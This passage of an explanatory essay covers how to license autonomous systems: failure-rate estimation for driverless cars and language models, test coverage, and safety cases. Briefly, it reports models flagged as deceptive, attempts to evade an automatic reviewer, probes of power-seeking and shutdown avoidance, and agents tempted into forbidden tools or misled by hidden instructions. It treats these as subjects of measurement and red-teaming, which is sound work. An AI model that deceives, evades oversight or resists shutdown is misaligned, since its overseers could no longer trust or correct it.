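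Autoware is an easy test of the method, though. At one crash every 332 miles, it would have 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic, which needs no special technique. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 33 million miles to have that many, so the method is most useful for cars good enough to be candidates for a licence. The only commercial system in the study, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, took just two predefined track tests and passed both.

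### Errors in the simulator

Importance sampling in a simulator can reduce the number of trials needed, but it estimates the failure rate only in that simulator. Feng, Sun and colleagues define "unbiased" to mean that their method has the same expected result as testing in their simulated ordinary traffic.

If the assumed frequency of an event is wrong, the estimated failure rate is wrong by the same factor. If fraudsters send one invoice in 20,000 rather than one in 100,000, the invoice agent's real failure rate is five times the estimate. In traffic, such errors can compound. Suppose a crash requires five unusual manoeuvres, and the simulator makes each of them 20% less likely than it really is. The crash is then about a third as likely in the simulator as on the road (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Unusual manoeuvres also have the fewest examples in recordings of human driving.

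Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against five years of Michigan crash records. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and real ones 3.00 times, and the types of crash occurred in similar proportions. This is good evidence that the simulated drivers collide with one another about as often as real drivers do. It is weaker evidence of how people behave around a driverless car, which may brake when no person would. Liu and colleagues also had no real data to check the simulated speeds, traffic density and waiting times at lights against.

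A simulator-based estimate leaves out crashes caused by anything the simulator doesn't model. Feng, Sun and colleagues refer to a scheme that describes a driving scenario in six layers, but they mainly model two, road geometry and moving objects. They leave others, including weather and temporary changes to the road, for later work. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather on roads with a 30 mph speed limit. Suppose a simulator without glare gives an estimate of one crash per million miles, with a sampling error of 10%. If glare causes two more crashes per million miles, the true rate is three times the estimate, far outside the stated error.

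With faster testing, 900 trials can reduce the sampling error to 10%, and the simulator soon becomes the main source of error. Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the approach could also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems. Each would need its own simulator and some equivalent of Michigan's crash records to check the simulator against.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and usually picks each at random according to probabilities it calculates. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one.

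Developers mostly measure such failures by counting. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI's safety reports. For the o1 model, a monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to about 100,000 synthetic prompts as deceptive. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, the report gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer, which supports only an upper bound on the true rate.

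*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) relies on some queries being much riskier than others. It measures each query's probability of producing a given harmful output, even if that output never appears in the test. It then extrapolates from the ten riskiest queries to estimate the risk of the riskiest query in a much larger set.

The extrapolation relies on the highest failure probabilities growing regularly as the number of queries increases. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. The forecast is sensitive to its starting points.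 If the riskiest of 1,000 queries had a probability of 10^−5 instead, the same method would give about one in 3,000 for the riskiest of 100,000.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to extract instructions. They tried these on two of Anthropic's Claude models and on the versions from before safety training. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low.

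Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a developer can compute from the model without sampling any output. In a test closer to the behaviour of an agent, Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it is free to act.

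Yang and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling produces a specified output. For their proposal distribution, they copy the model and train the copy to produce that output more often. This training changes the copy's internal weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and penalises it for straying too far from the original. Both models assign an exact probability to any text, so the importance weight is the ratio of the two probabilities.

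To check such estimates, the researchers needed events whose true probability they could find another way. They chose mostly harmless ones, such as a particular word appearing in the next 10 to 50 tokens. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word at each step, so even a text without the chosen word helps to establish how likely it was. The study covers 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. It used two models that are tiny by current standards, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (2.6 billion).

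The altered model needed about 1,100 samples to estimate a word's probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. These figures are for words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million of appearing in a 50-token text from GPT-2. Training the altered model took another 38,400 samples per event. Even counting that training, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling.

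The reduction in sampling was smaller when the event was more complicated. For three given words in any order, the best result was 196 times fewer samples than direct sampling, or 11 times less computing once training is included. For the more common combinations, direct sampling took less computing. Estimates for single words in 10-token texts also took about four times as many samples with Gemma-2 as with GPT-2.

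Reichherzer and colleagues study failures that a developer has already tried to remove through training. In their main example, the open model Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares two secret values. A plain comparison can leak information through its running time, while the safe version takes the same time whatever the values are. After training on safe code, the model writes the plain comparison so rarely that 2,000 attempts usually produce none.

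Reichherzer and colleagues compare the model before and after this training and push it in the opposite direction, past its original state, until failures are common. At one such setting, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. They use the probabilities of those failed outputs to estimate how steeply the failure rate is rising at that point. On a logarithmic scale the rate follows roughly a straight line, which they extend back to the model as trained to estimate its failure rate. Of 41 such estimates, some for rates as low as a few in 100,000, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting.

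They also applied importance sampling to the same failures, and on longer pieces of code it sometimes missed by a wide margin. These are five of the 12 results, with each estimate as a multiple of the direct count:

| Direct count, per 100,000 | Share of real failures that the amplified model also wrote | Importance sampling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
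| 110 | 61% | 4.56 | 1.26 |
| 390 | 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.08 | 1.88 |

In the top row, the amplified model failed often, but it never wrote any of the faulty programs that the real model writes. Importance sampling gave about one seventy-fifth of the true rate, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was only one fiftieth of the true rate. The straight line was much more accurate there because it does not require the same failures to appear, but it underestimated the lowest rate on the list by a factor of eight. An assessor could detect such errors from the second column, but calculating it requires the direct count that the method is supposed to replace.

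### Using these estimates for a licence

All of these methods estimate how often a predefined failure occurs. This limits them little for cars, because "crash" covers failures from almost any cause, including faults that nobody suspected. Software agents have no equivalent catch-all category. The invoice company can define a payment to the wrong account as a failure and write a program to detect it, but the resulting estimate would not count cases where the agent forwards confidential price lists to a competitor.

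Access is a further obstacle for language models. The hostile traffic can test a car without any knowledge of its software, but Yang and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, and Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires the full token probabilities of two versions of the model. Jones and colleagues showed that repeated sampling can replace the probabilities, but it takes much more computation. An outside examiner who can only send prompts and read answers could not use the two more efficient methods, so a licensing body would need either deeper access or the developer's own figures.

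The outputs in these studies are also much shorter than those of an agent, which may write thousands of tokens in a single task. An importance weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small variations compound. Suppose each ratio varies by about 30% around its average, independently of the others. Even if every trial failed, estimating the failure rate with 10% precision would take about 7,300 trials for a 50-token output and more than 10^20 for a 500-token output.

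Growth on that scale is not inevitable. Yang and colleagues found that their savings on single words held up between 10 and 50 tokens. A good proposal might also change the agent's behaviour only at a few decisive points. Tool use does not add to the problem either. If a bank would respond the same way to the same request from the altered agent and the original, the probability of its response cancels out of the weight. But nobody has yet shown that the approach works for a task of 100 steps. An altered agent that often sends money to fraudsters would also have to run against a simulated bank.

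A licence also has to cover the whole mix of tasks, but Yang and colleagues estimate failure rates for fixed prompts, as do Reichherzer and colleagues. An overall rate would require a separate estimate for each of many kinds of invoice. Jones and colleagues account for variation between queries, but they assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. That assumption fails when a fraudster learns from each failed attempt.

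These methods are therefore better at showing that an agent is too dangerous than at showing that it is safe enough. If the company finds one route to failure and estimates that it causes one wrong payment in 500, other routes can only raise the total failure rate. If the estimate is one in a million, the company still has to rule out routes that the proposal missed.

Ordinary trials limit how much those routes can add. If the agent pays 29,956 representative invoices without a mistake, its failure rate from all causes, including ones nobody has thought of, is at most one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Suppose importance sampling then gives an estimate of one in a million for payments to fraudsters. An unknown fault that misdirects one payment in 50,000 would be consistent with both results and would make the true rate about 20 times the estimate. To claim one in a million overall, the company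 would need some other reason to believe it had found every kind of failure that matters.

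## Measuring how much of the range of situations has been tested

One such reason would be that the tests covered every kind of situation the agent can meet. To check that, a tester needs a list of those situations and a way to count how many the tests include.

### Three levels of scenario

Engineers who test driverless cars describe scenarios at three levels of detail, which Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) set out in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "another car cuts in from the left". A logical scenario expresses the description as parameters, each with a range. The other car might start 5 to 50 metres ahead, travel up to 15 metres per second more slowly, and take two to six seconds to change lanes. A concrete scenario, the only kind that can be run as a test,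 gives each parameter a single value, such as 12 metres, 9 metres per second and three seconds.

A range of distances contains infinitely many values, so the tester has to pick a few. Suppose the tester tries cut-ins at 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 metres, and the car brakes correctly every time. All five tests would miss a fault that appears only between 8 and 12 metres, where the car switches from one sensor to another.

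Testers usually assume that a small change in the situation causes only a small change in behaviour. Neurohr and colleagues point out that this is doubtful for cars that use machine learning to recognise objects, because a minor change in the input can make such a system misclassify an object. They also warn that choosing values by how often they occur in traffic can leave out rare but dangerous combinations. *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) proposes acceptance criteria that account for these omissions by combining the share of the parameter space that the tests cover with the uncertainty that comes from testing only selected values.

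### Combinations of factors

Even with a few values per factor, adding factors soon produces too many combinations to test. Ten factors with five values each give 5^10, or 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per test, running each once would take 18.6 years.

Pairwise testing requires only that every value of each factor appear at least once with every value of every other factor. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough.

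The saving relies on the assumption that most failures need only a few interacting factors, which *TestifAI* (2026) states explicitly. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that pairwise testing does not examine combinations of more than two factors. The ten factors have 15,000 combinations of three values, and 40 tests can include at most 4,800 of them. If an agent misdirects a payment only when the supplier has new bank details, the bank times out and the invoice is in a foreign currency, 40 tests with full pairwise coverage would probably miss the fault.

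The result also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for systems that answer questions about images. The same is true for agents. *AgentCheck* (2026), a test bench for agents that use tools, has 12 types of tool fault, four in each of three categories. If an agent has five payment tools, covering every pair of fault and tool takes 60 tests. If the tester instead treats the fault's category and its position within that category as two separate factors, 20 tests would also score 100% for pairwise coverage, although they include only a third of the 60 combinations of fault and tool.

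### Coverage of recorded traffic

A tester can start from recorded situations instead of inventing combinations. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) describes each stretch of a drive by features that are either present or absent. With n independent features, there are 2^n classes of scenario. In the paper's example, a car turns left at a junction while another car approaches and a pedestrian crosses. Those three features give eight classes, so a database containing only that drive covers 12.5% of them. The method can also list the seven missing classes for the tester to look for. However, 20 features would give more than a million classes.

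De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, avoid this growth by checking one feature at a time. They sort recorded scenarios into scenario categories, such as cut-ins, and attach tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane". For each combination of a tag and a category, they count the scenarios but stop at a chosen number n. They then add up these counts and divide by the highest total possible:

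coverage(n) = [Σ_L Σ_C min(n, N(L, C))] / (n × |𝓛| × |𝓒|)

N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, |𝓛| is the number of tags, and |𝓒| is the number of categories. Coverage reaches 100% when every combination of tag and category has at least n scenarios. Counting at most n scenarios per combination prevents thousands of ordinary scenarios from making up for a missing rare one.

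De Gelder and colleagues applied the formula to drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles at six places on German motorways. Using ten categories and 18 tags, they extracted over 200,000 scenarios. All 180 combinations of tag and category had at least ten scenarios, so coverage(10) was 100%. Their counts give a coverage(100) of 96.6%, because nine combinations had fewer than 100 scenarios. The rarest combination, with 12, was a car changing lanes in front of another vehicle while a vehicle nearby moved to the right.

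The researchers also checked the opposite direction, whether the categories described everything in the recordings. In about 25% of the moments, none of the ten categories applied. Either there was no other vehicle around or none was doing anything on the list. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", raised this coverage to 100%. (The ego vehicle is the one whose viewpoint the scenario takes.)

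That was a reasonable addition, but it shows how easily a tester can improve the score. De Gelder and colleagues observe that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would cover every moment while leaving out important information. The tags have the same limitation, because all 18 describe vehicles and their movements. A database could score 100% without a single scenario in rain or darkness.

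### Estimating what nobody has seen

The situations a tester has already met give some information about how many are missing from a list because nobody has thought of them.

If one kind of situation accounts for one in 10,000 situations in real use, a tester needs about 30,000 random samples for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. The calculation is the same as for a zero-failure test.

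Meeting every one of several rare kinds takes longer, as it does for a collector who buys random packets of cards and wants the full set. For 100 kinds, each with a frequency of one in 10,000, the chance of meeting them all is approximately

(1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n)^100

which reaches 95% at about 76,000 samples. The tester needs only two and a half times as many samples for 100 kinds as for one, because the wait for most of them overlaps.

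In 2019, Hauer and colleagues turned this into a rule for deciding when to stop collecting driving data. The tester adds an imaginary new category with a chosen frequency to the known ones and simulates how many samples it takes to meet them all. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the rule to the same German motorway recordings, after a neural network had sorted the scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 categories. These are the numbers of scenarios they calculated for 95% confidence:

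| Frequency of the imaginary category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

In the top row, finer sorting raises the requirement almost tenfold, probably because some of the finer categories contain very few scenarios. A category with only one of the 9,841 scenarios the researchers used would need about 29,500 samples by itself. In the bottom row, the imaginary category is rarer than any known one and determines the result. Roßberg and colleagues describe the figures as approximations because they ran far fewer simulations than their formula required. They had also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and driving straight on were about equally common, unlike on a real motorway.

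The rule has a more basic limit, because the tester must assume how rare the missing category is and that only one is missing. Suppose 1,000 kinds of situation each have a frequency of one in 100,000, so that together they make up 1% of real use. After 30,000 samples, the tester would still not have met about 740 of them, and roughly one new situation in 135 would be of a kind missing from the tests.

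Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates the chance that the next task belongs to a category not yet seen. It divides the number of categories seen exactly once by the number of tasks sampled. If 40 categories appear exactly once among 10,000 tasks, the chance is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

This works because each of the 10,000 tasks was equally likely to come last. The last task is the first of its category only if no other task shares that category, which is true of 40 of the 10,000. The last task therefore had a 0.4% chance of belonging to a new category, and the next task has almost the same chance. The method needs no assumption about how many categories exist or how rare they are, but the tasks must be a random sample from real use.

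The estimate can be far more precise than the guarantee that comes with it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound by McAllester and Ortiz on the difference between the Good–Turing estimate and the truth. With N samples and 95% confidence, the difference is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/N)

For 10,000 tasks, the margin is 5.1 percentage points, so the guaranteed upper limit is 5.5% even though the estimate is 0.4%. Reducing the margin to 0.4 points would take about 1.6 million tasks.

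The guarantee also assumes that the tester chose the number of tasks in advance. In practice, developers check the results as they come in and stop when the results seem good enough, which makes errors more likely, as does extending a failed zero-failure test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it, but the bound applies to new kinds of failure rather than new kinds of task.

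The method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each session with the agent, bets that the session will not reveal a new kind of failure. The odds would be fair if new kinds appeared in exactly 10% of sessions. As long as the true chance is 10% or more, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler reaches $20, the developer can stop and claim with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10%. Early sessions usually reveal many new kinds of failure and would nearly bankrupt the gambler, so the method divides the money among bets that start at different times.

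Li and colleagues tried this on records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they distinguished 538 categories of failure. Their bound was tighter than comparable Good–Turing bounds, including one that does not allow repeated checking, but it took an average of 3,045 sessions to fall below 10%. This is a modest achievement, because at most a fifth of the sessions contained any failure. A 10% chance of a new kind of failure in the next session would also be far too high for most unsupervised work.

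Checking each session for failures is expensive, but a language model can do a first pass. In one version of the method, this cut the number of sessions that needed a reliable label from 3,045 to 896. However, the agent had to complete 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045, because the bound has to account for errors in the language model's labels.

These estimates depend on the categories too. If the company sorts invoices only into domestic and foreign, it will soon have seen both many times, and the Good–Turing estimate will be zero. A stricter measure in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) counts both untested situations and those tested fewer than a chosen number of times. This is useful because testing a situation once shows very little about how the agent handles it.

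### Why full coverage does not limit the failure rate

If an agent passes the only test in a category, that result does not rule out a 95% failure rate in the category. A suite with one test per category can therefore have full coverage but provide almost no information about how often the agent fails.

More categories make the problem worse if the number of tests stays the same. Each row below describes a suite of 3,000 trials without a failure, and every suite has full coverage of its own list:

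| Categories | Trials in each | Upper bound (95%) for each category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 95% |

The confidence level applies to each of these bounds separately. For 95% confidence that all 100 bounds in the third row hold together, the tester needs about 2.5 times as many trials in each category to support the same bounds.

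To get from categories to an overall failure rate, the tester needs to know how common each one is. If category i makes up a share w_i of real use and the agent fails in it at a rate of p_i, then

overall failure rate = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + … + w_Kp_K

Putting each category's upper bound into this formula is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the agent fails as often as the results allow in every category at once. If no trial fails, a better overall bound is about three times the largest value of w_i/n_i, where w_i is the frequency of category i and n_i is the number of trials in it. This is because, in the worst case, all the failures are in the category with the fewest trials relative to its frequency.

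Suppose the invoice company has 3,000 trials to spend. It can divide them in proportion to real use or equally among three types of invoice. If the agent makes no mistakes, the upper bounds are:

| Type of invoice | Share of real use | Trials in proportion | Upper bound | Equal trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 2,850 | 0.11% | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Credit note or part delivery | 4% | 120 | 2.5% | 1,000 | 0.30% |
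| New bank details | 1% | 30 | 9.5% | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| All invoices | 100% | 3,000 | 0.10% | 3,000 | 0.28% |

Only the proportional test supports the company's limit of one wrong payment in 1,000. But it cannot rule out that the agent mishandles nearly one in ten invoices with new bank details, which are the ones fraudsters send. That would be about 95 wrong payments in every 100,000 invoices. The equal test lowers that upper limit to three. Since payments to fraudsters are so costly, the company might sensibly prefer the equal test and then run more routine invoices to lower the upper limit on the overall error rate.

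A more detailed list of scenarios does not reduce the amount of testing. For driving, Neurohr and colleagues argue that a complete classification of scenarios is essential but saves effort only if the tester can justify leaving some classes out.

A random sample of real invoices can include types that are missing from the list, but hand-picked tests leave them out. If the company estimates that 0.4% of invoices are of unknown types and has no evidence about how the agent handles them, it has to allow for the agent getting all of them wrong. That would be four wrong payments in 1,000, four times the company's limit.

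### A coverage score for the invoice agent

Software agents have no standard list of situations to test. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when a set of agent tests is adequate, and developers rely on judgments specific to each project. One reason this is hard to fix, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), is that methods such as combinatorial testing assume a tester can divide possible inputs and actions into stable groups, and that assumption holds less well for agents.

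The simplest measure is tool coverage, one of five kinds of coverage that *AgentAssay* (2026) defines. It is the share of the agent's tools that were used during the tests, so tests that use three of ten tools score 30%. The score is the same whether the agent used a tool once in a trivial way or a hundred times in varied ways.

A more useful score for the invoice agent has to include the circumstances in which it uses each tool. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing routine and difficult tasks, cases near the limits of an agent's authority, faults in tools and data, and hostile inputs. Its example is a payment agent that has to stop and seek approval when an amount exceeds its authority. The company could define these five factors, taking the faults and hostile inputs from AgentCheck:

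| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | Bank transfer, foreign transfer, card, direct debit, payment link | 5 |
| Permission | Amount below the agent's limit, exactly at it, above it | 3 |
| Counterparty | Known supplier, known supplier with new bank details, new supplier, impostor | 4 |
| Fault | None, or one of eight, such as a timeout, stale data or an empty reply | 9 |
| Hostile input | None, or one of four, such as hidden instructions in a document | 5 |

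These factors have 5 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 5 = 2,700 combinations and 260 value pairs. Suppose the company has tested 300 routine invoices. The tests used all five payment tools, but every amount was below the limit, every supplier was known, and there were no faults or hostile inputs. Tool coverage is 100%, but pairwise coverage is only 10% because the tests include 26 of the 260 pairs.

The company can reach 100% coverage with 45 tests, and no fewer, because the nine fault settings and five hostile-input settings form 45 pairs. Even if those tests were a random sample of real invoices, passing all 45 would support an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than 6.4%. The 300 routine invoices support a bound of 1% for similar invoices. The 45-test suite has a much higher coverage score and is better at finding faults in unusual situations, but it is worse for estimating a failure rate, so the company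 needs both suites.

The 45 tests also run each combination only once, although the agent's behaviour can vary from run to run. If the agent mishandles a timeout during a foreign transfer one time in five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Running every test ten times would reduce that chance to 11% and take 450 trials.

### Generating scenarios for agents

Researchers have begun to generate such tests automatically. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) describes a program that reads the declared structure of a multi-agent system: which agents exist, which tools each may or may not use, and which agents can hand work to which others. Each of these relations becomes an item for the tests to cover. Ten systems built with OpenAI's software kit produced 403 items.

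A language model then writes user requests meant to trigger each item, and the program runs them to see whether they do. Triggering an item can take several attempts, because the tester cannot order an agent to take a particular route. In one system, the first agent was supposed to pass Spanish speakers to a Spanish-speaking agent, but it answered the first three requests itself. It made the handover on the fourth, which explicitly allowed one. With up to five attempts each, the requests triggered 54 of 75 permitted uses of tools and 36 of 48 handovers. Requests designed to tempt agents into using forbidden tools succeeded in 23 of 248 cases.

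Those 23 cases are concrete faults for developers to fix. The other 225 are weaker evidence of safety, since each restriction was tested with at most five attempts by one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, in a single run with simulated tools. Kahani and Bagherzadeh state that even full coverage of the structure does not guarantee safe behavior or correct answers.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures what existing safety tests leave out. Its system, SafeAudit, uses a language model to list possible sequences of tool calls and ways they could go wrong, then to write test cases with different users and circumstances. To decide whether a case is new, the researchers turn an existing set of tests into short safety rules and add them to the agent's instructions. If the agent still behaves unsafely in the case being checked, they count it as uncovered. This definition of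 "new" is practical because it depends on whether the rules work rather than on whether two cases look alike.

In one of the new cases, the user wants the agent to take the payment link from the same e-mail as the invoice. The agent replies to the right e-mail but takes the link from a different, forwarded conversation that may be malicious. A test that checked only whether the agent had answered the right supplier would miss the mistake.

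Chen and colleagues report that existing tests leave more than 20% of unsafe behaviour uncovered, but the figure varies widely. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the share of generated cases that stayed unsafe ranged from 13% to 78% across 12 settings. With the stronger GPT-5, it ranged from 7% to 13% across five settings. The main judge, another language model, classifies behaviour correctly 91.5% of the time, so its errors could account for a substantial part of the GPT-5 results. These percentages are shares of generated test cases and don't measure how often such cases arise in real use.

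As Chen and colleagues added test cases, the share of situations covered rose and then levelled off. Such a plateau could mean that a company has tested enough, but it could also mean that the generator has begun to produce variations of the same cases, and that a different generator might cover more.

The clearest check on whether higher coverage leads to better tests comes from Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*. They compared four ways of having a language model write test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. The model received only the agent's role and industry, a set of user types to combine with kinds of task, loose extracts from a knowledge base about the industry, or the same knowledge in structured form. The study generated 1,800 scenarios, compared them with a checklist of 125 legal requirements, and used them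 to look for 25 faults that the researchers had planted in agents:

| Information given to the model | Requirements covered | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| User types and kinds of task | 33% | 53% |
| Loose extracts | 45% | 57% |
| Structured knowledge | 48% | 40% |

Structured knowledge gave the highest coverage, but its advantage was statistically significant only against the user types. The same suites caught the fewest faults. With only 25 faults, that difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that covering more requirements helped to find faults. *M³-Test* notes a similar finding for neural networks, where tests that activate more neurons do not reliably expose more defects.

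Tuan founded the company that develops the software under study, and one person designed both the knowledge base and the checklist. The same model wrote and judged the scenarios in the main experiment. Tuan and Sanyal disclose all this and report the unfavourable results in full. Their proposed certificate would require tests to cover at least 95% of the applicable rules, about twice the share their best method covered.

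Planting faults is a common way to check a test suite. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method because the agents it tests have few real faults. Planted faults show whether the tests can catch mistakes the researchers thought of, but faults nobody anticipated may be harder to catch. Neither Kahani and Bagherzadeh, nor Chen and colleagues, nor Tuan and Sanyal compared coverage scores with how often agents later failed in real use, so nobody yet knows what score would justify a licence.

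A list of gaps can still help decide what the licence should allow. If the company cannot test how the agent handles new bank details, new suppliers and impostors, it can have the bank block payments of any size to new accounts, not only large ones. For misdirected payments, that leaves one type of counterparty instead of four and cuts the 2,700 combinations to 675. The company would still have to test that the block works.

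## What driving regulators require before approval

Road miles driven without incident, a crash rate from a simulator and a list of tested situations each support part of the claim that a car is safe. Driving regulators increasingly ask the manufacturer to combine them into one argument, called a safety case, which they then examine.

Vehicle approval used to rely mainly on fixed tests. To check a truck's emergency braking, for example, a tester drives it towards a stationary target at a set speed, and the system passes if it brakes hard enough. A driverless car must handle junctions, roadworks, cyclists and ambulances, often several at once, so no short list of tests can represent everything it has to do. A manufacturer that knows the list can also tune the car to pass without making it safer in other situations.

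The newest example of the change is a pair of UN rules from 2026. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted them said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

Tests supply much of the evidence for approval, and manufacturers have to run them in simulation, on a track and on public roads. They can use one kind of test to check another, for instance by staging the same cut-in on a track and in simulation and comparing the stopping distances.

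### What a safety case contains

A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them and arguments that connect the two. Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one part of a city. Its main claim might be that the taxis are no more dangerous there than taxis with human drivers. That claim depends on narrower ones, such as the claim that a taxi stops safely if a camera fails. The evidence for this might be 3,000 simulated camera failures and 40 staged on a track. In its argument, the company has to explain why the simulated failures resemble real ones and why 3,040 tests are enough.

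The approval form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer to describe the vehicle's operational design domain, its sensors and software, and what it does after a fault. The manufacturer must also supply its acceptance criteria, state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, and explain how it selected its nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, non-critical traffic situations. Critical scenarios include very unlikely events and conditions that keep the sensors from working properly, such as low sun shining into a camera. Failure scenarios involve a broken component.

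The UN rules also require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and dealing with hazards from development until the last car is retired. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), both the manufacturer and outsiders must audit this system periodically. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, report safety problems to the authorities and update its list of hazards based on what it learns.

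Combining many claims weakens the conclusion unless each is very well supported. If the main claim requires ten narrower ones to be true and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 50%. Even if the ten are independent, the assessor should be only about 60% sure that all are true (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). To be 95% sure of the main claim without assuming independence, the assessor would have to be 99.5% sure of each narrower one.

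### Who chooses the criteria

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also relies on a safety case. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for road tests and no acceptable level of risk.

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, has argued that a driving test works for people because the examiner can assume ordinary human judgment. A teenager whose test included no fallen power line will still know not to drive over one, but nobody can assume that about software. A safety case makes the developer explain why the car can handle situations that no test included, which gives an assessor something specific to dispute. Safety cases can also cover new technology without waiting for a committee to design new tests.

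One objection is that the company seeking approval also writes the claims, chooses the criteria and collects the evidence. It can set a target it already meets, or choose scenario categories so broad that its tests easily cover them.

Honest authors can also miss dangers if they start out convinced that the system is safe. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for about 30 years.

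Under the UN rules, an assessor checks a manufacturer's claims by running "confirmatory" tests in scenarios the assessor chooses. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed explanation of this rule, which allows some of these tests to be virtual. The explanation also suggests that assessors consult the manufacturer's system description and safety claims when choosing scenarios. This helps them target doubtful claims, but it may also steer them towards hazards the manufacturer has already thought of.

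A small number of confirmatory tests can expose a badly overstated safety case but cannot show that the failure rate is low. If an assessor picks 20 scenarios at random, a car that mishandles one scenario in ten has a 12% chance of passing them all, while a car that mishandles one in 100 has an 82% chance.

### The EU's one death in 10 million hours

A regulator could also limit the manufacturer's freedom by setting the criterion itself. The EU regulation comes close to doing so by defining unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than in a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. As first adopted, the regulation covered vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

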